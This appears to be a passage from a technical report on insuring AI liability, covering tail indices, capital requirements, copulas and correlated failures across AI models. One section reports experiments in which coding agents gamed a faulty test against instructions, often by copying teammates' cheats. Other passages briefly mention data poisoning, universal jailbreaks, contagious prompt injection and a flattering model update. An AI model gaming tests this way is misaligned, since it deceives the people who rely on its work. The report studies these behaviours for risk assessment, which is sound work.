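For ten losses a year at alpha = 1.5, the required capital is 2,000^(1/1.5), or about $159 million. This is 4.6 times the $34 million required for one loss a year.

Dacorogna and colleagues use a formula for the largest loss in a period that provides a check on the approximation. It assumes that losses arrive at random at a constant average rate. For the assistant, the probability that the year's largest loss stays below x million dollars is exp(−10/x^1.5), which reaches 99.5% at $158 million. The approximation gives about the same figure, so it amounts to holding capital for the largest loss and ignoring the rest. The other nine losses cost $3 million each on average, and adding them brings the figure to about $186 million. With lighter tails, the omitted losses are larger relative to the approximation. At alpha = 2, the approximation gives $45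 million, and the other nine losses would cost $18 million in an average year.

Capital is far more sensitive to the tail index than to the number of losses. At alpha = 1.5, doubling the number of losses from ten to twenty a year raises required capital by 59%, to $252 million. Keeping ten losses but lowering alpha to 1.2 raises it to about $560 million. At alpha = 0.7, ten losses a year would require $52 billion. This is 27 times the capital for one loss, so a single insurer covering all ten losses would need more capital than ten separate insurers covering one each would need combined.

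### Tail indices from other risks

Chen and Wang have collected tail indices from many fields. These are the ones closest to insurance:

| Losses | Evidence | Tail index |
|---|---|---|
| Operational losses at banks | More than 40,000 losses in eight business lines | 0.7–1.2 |
| Cyber losses | Two studies, one with 1,579 incidents from an operational-risk database | 0.6–0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | Losses from past accidents | 0.6–0.7 |
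| Fraud in companies | Sizes of detected frauds | 0.65 |
| Large commercial property losses | Claims at two Lloyd's syndicates | Well below 1 |
| Marine losses | Claims at a French insurer | About 0.9 |
| Fire losses | Claims held by a reinsurance broker in Belgium | About 1 |
| Earthquakes | Seismic theory | 0.6–1.5 |

Chen and Wang chose their examples to show that infinite-mean models occur in practice, so their list does not measure how common such tails are. No one would expect claims for dented cars, for example, to have a tail index of 0.7.

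Operational losses are the best comparison for AI liability, because bank regulators count legal losses as operational. In 2004, Marco Moscadelli analysed 40,000 operational losses using data from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors. Six of the eight business lines had an estimated tail index below 1, which implies an infinite mean. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that only two of those six were significantly below 1 at the 95% level, so even this much data did not establish whether the mean is infinite for most of the lines.

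Cyber researchers have since disagreed about whether the average loss is finite. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that losses between 2008 and 2020 had infinite means, largely regardless of industry or type of event.

From the French data, by contrast, Dacorogna and colleagues estimate a tail index of 1.24, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. They regard a finite mean as necessary for insurability. Their range of 1.21 to 1.26 overstates the precision of the estimate, because they obtained it by leaving out a tenth of the data at a time. When they applied the older Hill estimator to the same losses, the 95% interval ran from about 0.73 to 1.8. In the running example, capital is $1.4 billion at the low end of that interval and $18 million at the high end. The complaints also came from people and companies in rural and suburban France, few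 of whom could lose as much as a multinational.

The largest entries in the databases probably cause some of the disagreement, because they influence the estimate most. Peters and colleagues warn that recorded cyber losses of $1 billion or more tend to be rounded, and that the companies involved may never pay them in full. When the researchers removed the largest losses and re-estimated the index, the result depended on how many they had removed. A database of AI losses built from the sums in plaintiffs' complaints will have the same problem.

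The few claims above $1 million produced 88% of AXA XL's cyber losses over a decade, according to *Large loss claims account for 88% of all its global cyber losses* (2025). That share alone does not determine the tail index, which depends on how the losses above $1 million are distributed. In a pure Pareto distribution, the largest 1% of losses make up 10% of the total at alpha = 2, 22% at alpha = 1.5, and 41% at the French estimate of 1.24.

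In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) measured the size of an event by its number of victims instead of its loss. They used a language model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that hit at least two organizations. The largest was the mass theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The victim counts fit a power law with a tail index of 0.74. (The paper gives the exponent of the density, 1.74, which is always one higher.) Extrapolating from this, they expect an event 100 times the size of MOVEit about once in 206 years. They estimate that it would cost up to $200 billion and conclude that the world's insurers could bear it.

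That conclusion depends on stopping at $200 billion. By the same method, an event of at least $2 billion is expected about every four years, which adds roughly $0.5 billion to the average annual cost. An event of $200 billion, expected every 206 years, adds about $1 billion a year, and one of $2 trillion, expected about every 900 years, adds $2.2 billion. When the tail index is below 1, the rarest events contribute the most to the expected cost. The return periods are also very uncertain. The 206 years is an average over 10,000 resampled datasets, with a standard deviation of 621 years.

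### What AI incidents show

The public record contains too few payments to estimate a tail index for AI liability, but there is some evidence about frequency. Trout and colleagues built indexes of AI incidents and AI usage for 2023 to 2025, hoping to find a measure like deaths per mile driven. Incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%, so incidents per unit of usage fell by some 80% over the period.

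The incident index averages four series: reports in the public AI Incident Database, lawsuits over generative AI, and two sets of disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic about banned accounts and harmful content. Each series is set to 1 in its first year of data where possible. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages, the volume of text processed, and companies' spending on AI models, which counts double. To test the result, Trout and colleagues removed each series and each pair of series in turn. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 cases. In the exception, the incident index contained only the companies' own disclosures, which had hardly any data for 2023.

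The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. Three annual figures cannot formally establish a trend. The incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that a company blocked and allegations that no court has tested. Businesses have good reason to keep quiet about their own AI failures, so the failures that matter most to commercial insurers are largely missing. The index also contains no information about the size of losses. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that carried out the analysis and would benefit if customers and reinsurers came to see AI as insurable.

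A less encouraging comparison in the same appendix uses figures for a single company, OpenAI. Its content-moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only an eighth. Better detection may partly explain the small drop, since a company that looks harder for violations finds more of them.

An insurer can benefit from the falling ratio only if its premiums keep up with usage, as Trout and colleagues recommend. Charging by usage would bring in 4.5 times the premium each year for twice as many incidents. Charging by headcount or revenue might bring in hardly any more. Capital depends on the number of incidents, whatever the premium is based on, and at alpha = 1.5 it would rise by 59% each time incidents doubled.

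Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail of loss severity is getting thicker. Their examples include a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 and a 2025 suit in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, blames false statements in Google's AI search results for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. They expect that wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions. They also cite Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser when their safeguards are off.

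Rising record losses are weaker evidence of a thicker tail than they appear, because the largest of many losses tends to exceed the largest of a few. If the number of incidents grew 3.8-fold, as it did in the incident index over two years, and the tail index stayed at 1.5, the typical largest loss would rise 2.4-fold without any change in the distribution. The jump from an 800-dollar refund to tens of millions of dollars is far bigger, but the larger sum is a plaintiff's claim, not a payment. The better argument for a thicker tail is that companies now let AI systems do things that can cause more damage.

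### Whether a loss model can have an infinite mean

No real loss is infinite. A developer can pay out only what it owns and what its insurers owe it, and the world's money is limited. Many people reject any tail index of 1 or less, which implies an infinite mean, for this reason alone. Chen and Wang accept that losses are limited but defend infinite-mean models, arguing that they fit many sets of losses better than the alternatives and lead to useful conclusions about risk.

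Even a simple calculation can produce an infinite mean. As Chen and Wang point out, dividing 1 by a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 gives a result with an infinite mean. This is exactly the model of the chat assistant's loss at alpha = 1. In real claims data, the average claim would never settle down as more claims came in. At alpha = 1, every tenfold increase in the number of claims adds about $2.3 million to the typical average claim. An insurer that based its premium on its first hundred claims would probably find it too low after a thousand, and too low again after ten thousand.

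VaR stays finite when alpha falls below 1, but the expected loss does not. As alpha falls from 1.05 to 0.95, the VaR-based capital required for the assistant rises from $155 million to $264 million, while the expected loss goes from $21 million to infinity. An actuary could therefore use an infinite-mean model to set VaR-based capital, but would have to choose a maximum loss before using it to set a premium.

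Chen and Wang's defence does not help with that decision, because a model that fits losses up to $1 billion may be quite wrong about losses of $100 billion, and the premium depends heavily on those larger losses. At alpha = 0.7, the assistant's expected loss is $24 million if the largest possible loss is $1 billion, and $103 million if it is $100 billion.

The claim of a better fit doesn't always hold either. Henderson and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, fit their victim counts about as well as the power law did. A power law that falls off exponentially at very large sizes also fit about as well. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* acknowledges that nobody can be certain that real data come from an infinite-mean model.

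Practical constraints should also limit losses. Henderson and colleagues recall that during NotPetya, a destructive malware attack in 2017, companies that heard the news switched off their computers before the malware could reach them. A developer can similarly withdraw a faulty model, which would prevent further injuries but would not reduce claims over books the company had already copied or advice its users had already followed. Those claims are limited by what the developer can pay. A start-up may be able to pay only a few million dollars, while Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could pay far more than any AI settlement so far. An insurer can set a much lower limit on its own losses in the policy.

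## Modelling how losses from different AI products move together

A tail index describes one product's losses. An insurer that covers both the chat assistant and the coding agent also needs to know how often both will have very large losses in the same year. That depends on what could cause large losses for both products.

### Why losses coincide

Trout and colleagues sort the causes of accumulation risk into three types. A single point of failure is a component that many products depend on. They use "correlation" narrowly, to mean an outside event that raises losses across unconnected products. A systemic risk arises from how AI agents interact.

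If the assistant and the coding agent run on the same base model, a fault in that model can cause both to fail. For example, if the developer retrains the model to be more agreeable, the assistant might start to encourage users' delusions while the coding agent carries out unsafe instructions that it used to question. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found that it reinforced delusions. Shared tools can also cause several products to fail together. Security researchers found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent built on Agentforce, a product of the software company Salesforce.

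Most large models learn from much the same public text, so an attacker who plants corrupted material in it could compromise the models of several rival developers. Other attacks need no access to the training data. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the safeguards of many models, and a contagious prompt injection is a hidden instruction that one agent passes on to the next. Trout and colleagues class these attacks as sources of correlated losses, but note that researchers have so far only demonstrated them and that none has caused a major loss. They add that companies rebuild much of the technology every few months, so claims from a hidden flaw have less time to accumulate than claims from a toxic chemical.

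A court ruling can raise losses even when the products stay the same. If an appeal court widens developers' liability, claims involving the assistant and the coding agent both become more expensive, including claims that are already open. The same happens to claims against every other developer in the jurisdiction, so an insurer cannot avoid this risk by choosing customers that use different models. Trout and colleagues recall that unexpected shifts in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the American liability market close to collapse in the 1980s.

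One example of a systemic risk comes from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users coaxed it into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot's web searches then turned up those posts, which made the character easier to bring out again, even though no component had failed and nobody had planned an attack.

Most companies that build products on another company's model keep a second provider's model as a backup. The backup protects them well against an outage, but much less against liability if it makes the same mistakes as the first model.

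### From correlation to copulas

The European standard formula reduces all of these causes to one correlation for each pair of business lines. Correlation suits elliptical losses, according to *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), but it can make even perfect dependence between skewed liability losses look weak. If an assistant's losses have a tail index of 3, a coding agent's have a tail index of 2.1, and the two are comonotonic, so that each is extreme exactly when the other is, their correlation is only 0.66. This is because correlation measures how closely two losses follow a straight line, and the coding agent's losses grow much faster than the assistant's.

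A copula avoids this problem by working with percentiles instead of dollars. Let F₁(x) be the probability that the assistant's loss is at most x, and F₂(x) the same for the coding agent. A loss that only one year in 200 exceeds has a percentile of 0.995, whether it amounts to $14 million or $200 million. The copula C(u₁, u₂) is the probability that the assistant's percentile is at most u₁ and the coding agent's is at most u₂. Sklar's theorem, from 1959, connects it to the losses:

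P(X₁ ≤ x₁ and X₂ ≤ x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂)).

Every joint distribution has this form, and combining any copula with any pair of loss distributions gives a valid joint distribution. An actuary can therefore estimate each product's tail index first and then choose the dependence separately. C(u₁, u₂) is u₁ × u₂ for independent losses and the smaller of u₁ and u₂ for comonotonic losses. The chance that both losses exceed percentile u is 1 − 2u + C(u, u). At u = 0.995, this is one year in 40,000 for independent losses and one in 200 for comonotonic losses.

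Haugh (2016) notes in *An Introduction to Copulas* that the copula is unique only if both loss distributions are continuous. A product with no claims in nine years out of ten doesn't meet this condition, because its claim-free years all tie at a loss of zero. Many copulas then fit the same losses equally well, so the actuary has to choose one.

Copulas are easy to simulate. For a Gaussian copula, which borrows its dependence from the normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5, one simulated year goes as follows:

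1. Draw two independent standard normal numbers, say Z₁ = 2 and Z₂ = 1.
2. Mix them to create the correlation: Y₁ = Z₁ = 2, and Y₂ = 0.5 × Z₁ + √(1 − 0.5²) × Z₂ = 1.87.
3. Look up each one's percentile in the normal distribution: U₁ = 0.977 and U₂ = 0.969.
4. Turn each percentile into a loss with (1 − U)^(−1/alpha). At alpha = 2, the assistant loses $6.6 million and the coding agent $5.7 million.

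With more products, the actuary does the mixing in step 2 with a matrix calculation called a Cholesky decomposition. The Student t copula also requires drawing a number ξ from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. The actuary divides both Y₁ and Y₂ by √(ξ/ν) and then uses the t distribution in step 3. If ν is 4 and ξ is 1, the division doubles both numbers, and the losses become $11.1 million and $9.9 million. With ν at 4, ξ is 1 or less in about 9% of years. Because both products share one ξ, a low draw pushes both towards an extreme at once.

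Two other common copulas have explicit formulas, in which θ sets the strength of the dependence:

- Gumbel: C(u₁, u₂) = exp(−[(−ln u₁)^θ + (−ln u₂)^θ]^(1/θ)), with θ at least 1
- Clayton: C(u₁, u₂) = (u₁^(−θ) + u₂^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), here with θ above 0

The Clayton copula makes very small losses coincide. To make very large losses coincide instead, an actuary simulates percentiles from it and replaces each percentile U with 1 − U, which gives the survival Clayton copula.

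### Joint extremes

Tail dependence is the limit, as u approaches 1, of the probability that one loss exceeds its percentile u given that the other exceeds its own. For a copula C, this probability is (1 − 2u + C(u, u))/(1 − u). For the Gumbel copula, C(u, u) = u^(2^(1/θ)), so the limit is 2 − 2^(1/θ). The Gaussian and t results below are in *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012), and the Gumbel and Clayton results in *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013).

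| Copula | Tail dependence of large losses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 for any correlation below 1 | 0 |
| Student t | 2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))), where T is the t distribution function with ν + 1 degrees of freedom | 0.25 for ν = 4, ρ = 0.5 |
| Gumbel | 2 − 2^(1/θ) | 0.59 for θ = 2 |
| Clayton | 0 (for small losses, 2^(−1/θ)) | 0 |
| Survival Clayton | 2^(−1/θ) | 0.71 for θ = 2 |

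These examples differ in overall dependence as well as tail dependence. For a fair comparison, the parameters can be set so that all five copulas have the same Kendall's tau, a correlation that uses only ranks. For two years picked at random, tau is the probability that the year with the larger assistant loss also has the larger coding-agent loss, minus the probability that it has the smaller one. At a tau of 1/3, the same year is worse for both products two times out of three.

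| Copula | Chance that the coding agent exceeds its 0.5% VaR if the assistant does | Both exceed it about once in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent losses (tau = 0) | 0.5% | 40,000 years |
| Clayton, θ = 1 | 1.0% | 20,000 years |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | 9.9% | 2,000 years |
| Student t, ν = 4, ρ = 0.5 | 28% | 720 years |
| Gumbel, θ = 1.5 | 41% | 480 years |
| Survival Clayton, θ = 1 | 50% | 400 years |

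At alpha = 2, the last column gives the time between years in which both products lose more than $14.1 million. This time varies 50-fold between copulas with the same rank correlation. A few dozen ordinary years of claims would hardly help an insurer tell these copulas apart, because they differ most in years that almost never occur.

The Gaussian copula has a tail dependence of zero, but the link between losses weakens only gradually as they become more extreme. At the 0.5% level, a bad year for the assistant still makes a bad year for the coding agent about 20 times as likely as it would be if the losses were independent. At a level that each loss exceeds once in 10,000 years, the conditional probability falls to 2.3% for the Gaussian copula, compared with 26% for the t copula. The Gaussian copula was the preferred model for pricing securities backed by pools of loans before the 2008 financial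 crisis, and Haugh describes it as having since become infamous.

Uncorrelated losses can still be extreme at the same time. For example, a t copula with four degrees of freedom and a correlation of zero has a tail dependence of about 0.08. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* concludes from the t distribution that there is no general relation between linear correlation and tail dependence. Insurance capital is held for extreme events, but *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* considers correlation adequate only for events of moderate size.

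With more than two products, the usual Gumbel and Clayton copulas treat every pair alike, so they cannot describe a book in which only some products share a base model. A t copula allows a different correlation for each pair, though all pairs share one value of the degrees-of-freedom parameter ν.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

No insurer has enough claims data to choose between these copulas for AI products. But researchers have a lot of data on a related question, whether different models get the same things wrong.

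*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses data from two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong answers. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

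On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement between models by about seven percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about the same amount. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will be common to all of them. Buying from two suppliers would then protect a business less each year.

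In the same paper, Kim and colleagues also studied a case closer to a liability claim. They had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions, then simulated up to 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms, about a fifth of applicants got no interview from any of them, compared with only 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so model error doesn't explain the whole gap. But an applicant whom the models wrongly marked down could have a claim against 20 employers at once.

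Forecasting errors give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the average almost unchanged, at 0.78. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

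The three models are now old, and part of the correlation comes from how it is measured. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias, because both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction each time.

Copies of a single model are more alike than models from different families. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave small open models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. The paper converts this into an effective number of independent agents:

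N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With N = 10 and ρ = 0.68, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more agents cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 1.5. Ten agents from different families would be equivalent to about 2.2. The formula compares the variance of an average across agents with the variance if the agents were independent, so it is a guide to ordinary fluctuations, not extremes, and is undefined for losses with infinite variance.

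Begin and colleagues also found that a common training step increased the correlation between errors. In this step, developers train a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the one people prefer. In a family of open models whose makers had published each training stage, the step raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one almost nine times as large. Training that makes a model more helpful may therefore make its copies fail together more often. The tests covered only questions with two possible answers.

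### The choice of baseline

All these studies compare models' agreement with what independent models would produce, but researchers disagree about how to define independence. For example, suppose two models each answer 90% of the easy half of a test correctly and 10% of the hard half, and their errors on any given question are independent. Both would be wrong on 41% of questions, compared with the 25% that their overall accuracy of 50% suggests, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.64. This correlation comes entirely from variation in the questions' difficulty, since the models share no flaw.

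Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. (Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers.) Most of the excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models the correlation went from strongly positive to slightly negative. This result isn't conclusive, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models. If every model in the data has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they appeared almost uncorrelated, and the correlation emerged as models from other companies were added. The paper also proves that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

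Tieman and Markou (2026) partly adjust for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which tests all 703 pairs of 38 newer models on ten benchmarks. Their baseline allows for wrong answers that are common across models, but it uses each model's overall error rate, so some of the shared failure they measure may still reflect questions that are hard for all models. They then looked for a way to predict which pairs fail together. Similarity in the meaning of two models' answers did not help, as shared failure was 0.14 (where 0 is chance) for both the most and the least similar pairs. A measure based on how well a compression program can shorten two models' answers together did better, with shared failure falling from 0.17 among the most similar pairs to 0.09 among the most different.

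The association was modest and had the same direction on all ten benchmarks, but it was statistically clear on only four. An insurer could run such a test on its customers' models without access to their internals. Even the most different pairs of models failed together more often than they would by chance, so the test could help an insurer reduce dependence but not remove it.

### Agents that copy one another

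Benchmarks test each model alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see one another's work, involving 20,111 agents and six leading models. Most agents had to solve a programming problem in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% did so anyway, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

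Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the team's record went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents lowered the share of cheats after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

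An underwriter who tested the coding agent by itself would have seen the 7% rate but not the 94% rate. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how its models will behave. The cheating also did not spread to a second problem in the same networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

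A copula is a poor tool for contagion because it describes a year's losses without the order in which they happen. Jang and Oh (2020), in *A Bivariate Compound Dynamic Contagion Process for Cyber Insurance*, model that order using two types of loss, each with a claim rate that changes over time. An outside event, such as a new attack method, raises both rates together. Each claim also raises the rate of further claims of its own type, and every increase then fades. For example, if a claim adds 2 to the yearly rate and the increase fades at a rate of 4 a year, the claim leads to 2/4 = 0.5 further claims on average. Those lead to 0.25 more, and so on, for an average total of two claims including the original.

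The same mathematics could describe lawsuits, since one successful suit encourages others. But in Jang and Oh's version, a claim against the assistant never makes a claim against the coding agent more likely. An insurer worried about a fault spreading from one product to the other would have to add a link between their claims and estimate its strength.

### From shared mistakes to shared losses

There are good reasons not to use an error correlation, such as 0.77, as the dependence between two products' liability losses.

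The benchmark studies give every model the same questions, so mistakes can coincide only because a question was hard. Such mistakes will not coincide between the chat assistant and the coding agent, which do different work for different people. A change in the underlying model could affect both, as the GPT-4o update might have done. A benchmark that tests fixed versions of each model cannot measure how often such changes happen or how widely they affect products. It also counts every wrong answer equally, although nearly all wrong answers cause no loss and a very few lead to lawsuits.

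Two products can fail in exactly the same years and still have losses with no tail dependence. Suppose a fault strikes both the assistant and the coding agent in 10% of years, and neither has losses in other years. When a fault occurs, separate courts decide the two losses independently, and each loss exceeds x million dollars with probability 1/x², a tail index of 2. Across all years, each loss exceeds x million dollars with probability 0.1/x², so the 0.5% VaR is √20 million dollars, or about $4.5 million. If the assistant's loss exceeds that amount, a fault has occurred, so the coding agent's loss also exceeds it with probability 1/20, or 5%. This is ten times the probability for fully independent losses. But at higher thresholds this conditional probability, 1/x², falls towards zero, so the tail dependence is zero.

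Conversely, two products' largest losses can move together even when their errors are unrelated. Suppose each product's mistakes have a base cost of $1 million or $2 million with equal probability, independently of the other's, and the state of the law multiplies both costs by the same factor S, where P(S > s) = 1/s² for s of at least 1. Both losses exceed a large amount x when S times the smaller base cost exceeds x. The tail dependence is therefore the average square of the smaller base cost divided by the average square of a single base cost, or 1.75/2.5 = 0.7. A benchmark would show no correlation between the products' errors, even though a disastrous loss for one would coincide with a disastrous loss for the other 70% of the time.

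For AI liability, the second example seems to describe extreme losses more realistically, because one ruling on what developers owe can change the value of every open claim. An insurer that accepts this should choose a copula with upper tail dependence, such as the t, Gumbel or survival Clayton, even if its customers' models make quite different mistakes. The benchmark results can help it decide which products are likely to fail together, but they contain no information about S, which the actuary has to judge from legal history, such as the doctrinal shifts of the 1980s.

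## Capital for the sum of several products' losses

An insurer that covers both the chat assistant and the coding agent pays the sum of their losses, so its capital is the VaR of that sum. For the same two products, the 99.5% VaR can take very different values, depending on how their losses move together:

| Dependence between the two losses | Alpha = 2 ($ million) | Alpha = 0.7 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
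| Independent | 22.0 | 5.2 |
| Gumbel copula, θ = 1.5 | 26 | 4.4 |
| Comonotonic | 28.3 | 3.9 |
| Worst possible | 40.0 | 10.4 |

Comonotonic losses are the easiest case. Both products have their one-in-200-year loss in the same year, so their VaRs add. The total is 2 × √200, or $28.3 million, at alpha = 2 and 2 × 200^(1/0.7), or $3.9 billion, at alpha = 0.7.

For two independent losses, the single-loss approximation gives a VaR of (2/0.005)^(1/alpha), or 400^(1/alpha), which is $20 million at alpha = 2 and $5.2 billion at alpha = 0.7. This first-order figure ignores the smaller loss. At alpha = 2 the smaller loss averages about $2 million, and the exact VaR is $22.0 million. At alpha = 0.7 the exact VaR differs from the approximation by less than 1%.

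The first-order result has a general form. If V₁ and V₂ are the separate VaRs, independent losses with the same tail index need about

(V₁^alpha + V₂^alpha)^(1/alpha).

At alpha = 2, this is the regulators' square-root formula with a correlation of zero. The square-root formula can therefore give a sensible answer even though the variance it relies on is infinite. At alpha = 0.7, it gives $2.7 billion, about half of what the insurer needs.

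### When pooling saves capital

For n independent losses with the same distribution, the same approximation gives a VaR of (n/p)^(1/alpha). Held separately, the losses would need n × (1/p)^(1/alpha). Dividing the first by the second gives the diversification ratio for very large losses:

n^(1/alpha − 1).

| Tail index (alpha) | 2 losses | 10 losses | 100 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
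| 2 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 2.7 | 7.2 |

To see why the ratio crosses 1 at alpha = 1, suppose ten insurers each cover one loss and agree to split all ten equally. An insurer's share then exceeds x only if one of the losses exceeds 10x. At alpha = 2, a loss above 10x is a hundredth as likely as one above x. Any of the ten losses could be that large, so sharing makes an insurer a tenth as likely to pay more than x. At alpha = 0.7, a loss above 10x is still a fifth as likely as one above x, so with ten losses, sharing makes an insurer twice as likely to pay more than x. Sharing makes each insurer's losses smaller but more frequent, and when alpha is below 1, the added frequency outweighs the smaller size.

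The table overstates the savings for large pools. At alpha = 2, the formula gives $141 million for 100 losses, which is less than the $200 million they cost on average. Adding the expected cost of the other 99 losses brings the figure to about $339 million and the ratio to 0.24. As the pool grows, the ratio tends to 0.14, which is the mean of a single loss divided by its VaR.

An insurer may not know whether the tail index of its losses is above or below 1. For the French cybercrime losses, the 95% interval for the index ran from about 0.73 to 1.8. Pooling ten losses cuts capital by 64% if the index is at the top of that interval and more than doubles capital if it is at the bottom.

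### A penalty at every level

The ratio describes only extreme losses, so one might hope that pooling still helps at more ordinary levels. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that for Pareto losses with infinite means it never does. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent losses with the same tail index of 1 or less, and let the shares θ₁, …, θₙ be positive and add up to 1. Then

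P(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > x) > P(X₁ > x) for every x above 1.

The pool's VaR therefore exceeds the sum of the separate VaRs at every probability level. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should prefer bearing one whole loss to bearing a share of each.

Equal shares of two losses at alpha = 1 allow a direct check. The total exceeds x with probability 2/x + 2 ln(x − 1)/x² if the losses are independent and 2/x if they are comonotonic. The extra term is small but positive for x above 2, and it raises the 99.5% VaR from $400 million for comonotonic losses to $406 million for independent ones.

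The published proof covers any shares. For two losses at alpha = 1, it goes as follows:

1. Let δ = (x − θ₁)/θ₂. If X₂ is at least δ, the pool reaches x even when X₁ is at its minimum of 1, because θ₁ + θ₂δ = x. This happens with probability 1/δ.
2. If X₂ is below δ, it is still at least 1. The pool then reaches x whenever X₁ is at least (x − θ₂)/θ₁. The probability of that is θ₁/(x − θ₂), which is greater than θ₁/x.
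3. Because the losses are independent, the pool reaches x with a probability greater than 1/δ + (θ₁/x)(1 − 1/δ).
4. Substituting θ₂δ = x − θ₁ reduces this expression to 1/x, which is the probability that a single loss reaches x.

The proof extends to more losses by adding them one at a time. It also extends to heavier tails, with a tail index alpha below 1, because a loss with tail index 1 has tail index alpha after it is raised to the power 1/alpha. This function curves upwards, so the average of the transformed losses is at least as large as the transform of the original losses' average, and the inequality still holds.

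If losses have finite means, pooling them must lower VaR at some level unless they are comonotonic. Suppose pooling never lowered VaR. ES is an average of VaRs, so pooling would never lower ES either. But the ES of a pool never exceeds the sum of the separate ES figures, so the two would have to be equal at every level, which happens only for comonotonic losses. *VaR at Its Extremes* (Mohammed, 2025) shows that pooling can raise VaR at every level only if at least two of the products' losses have infinite means.

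Pooling also cannot save capital at every level. *Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables* (2025) cites a proof by Imamura and Kato that, for losses with finite means, the VaR of the total can stay at or below the sum of the individual VaRs at every level only if the losses are comonotonic, in which case pooling saves nothing. Mohammed extends this to all non-negative losses. At alpha = 2, for example, pooling the two independent products saves capital only for p below about 15%. The median of their total is $3.1 million, more than the $2.8 million sum of their medians.

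### Dependence that preserves the penalty

The proof uses independence only in its third step, and some negative dependence makes that step easier. The proof still works if learning that one loss is small never makes it more likely that the others are small too. *Risk aggregation and stochastic dominance for a class of heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) weakens the condition further, to negative lower orthant dependence, which means that the chance of all the losses being small together is no greater than under independence.

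Negative dependence is not the main worry for AI products, but Chen, Embrechts and Wang's result also applies to losses that occur only when an event triggers them. The triggers may depend on one another in any way, or be the same event, provided they do not affect the size of the losses. The earlier example is such a case, because a fault strikes both products in the same 10% of years and separate courts decide the losses. At a tail index of 1 or less, the insurer would still face a capital penalty for covering both products.

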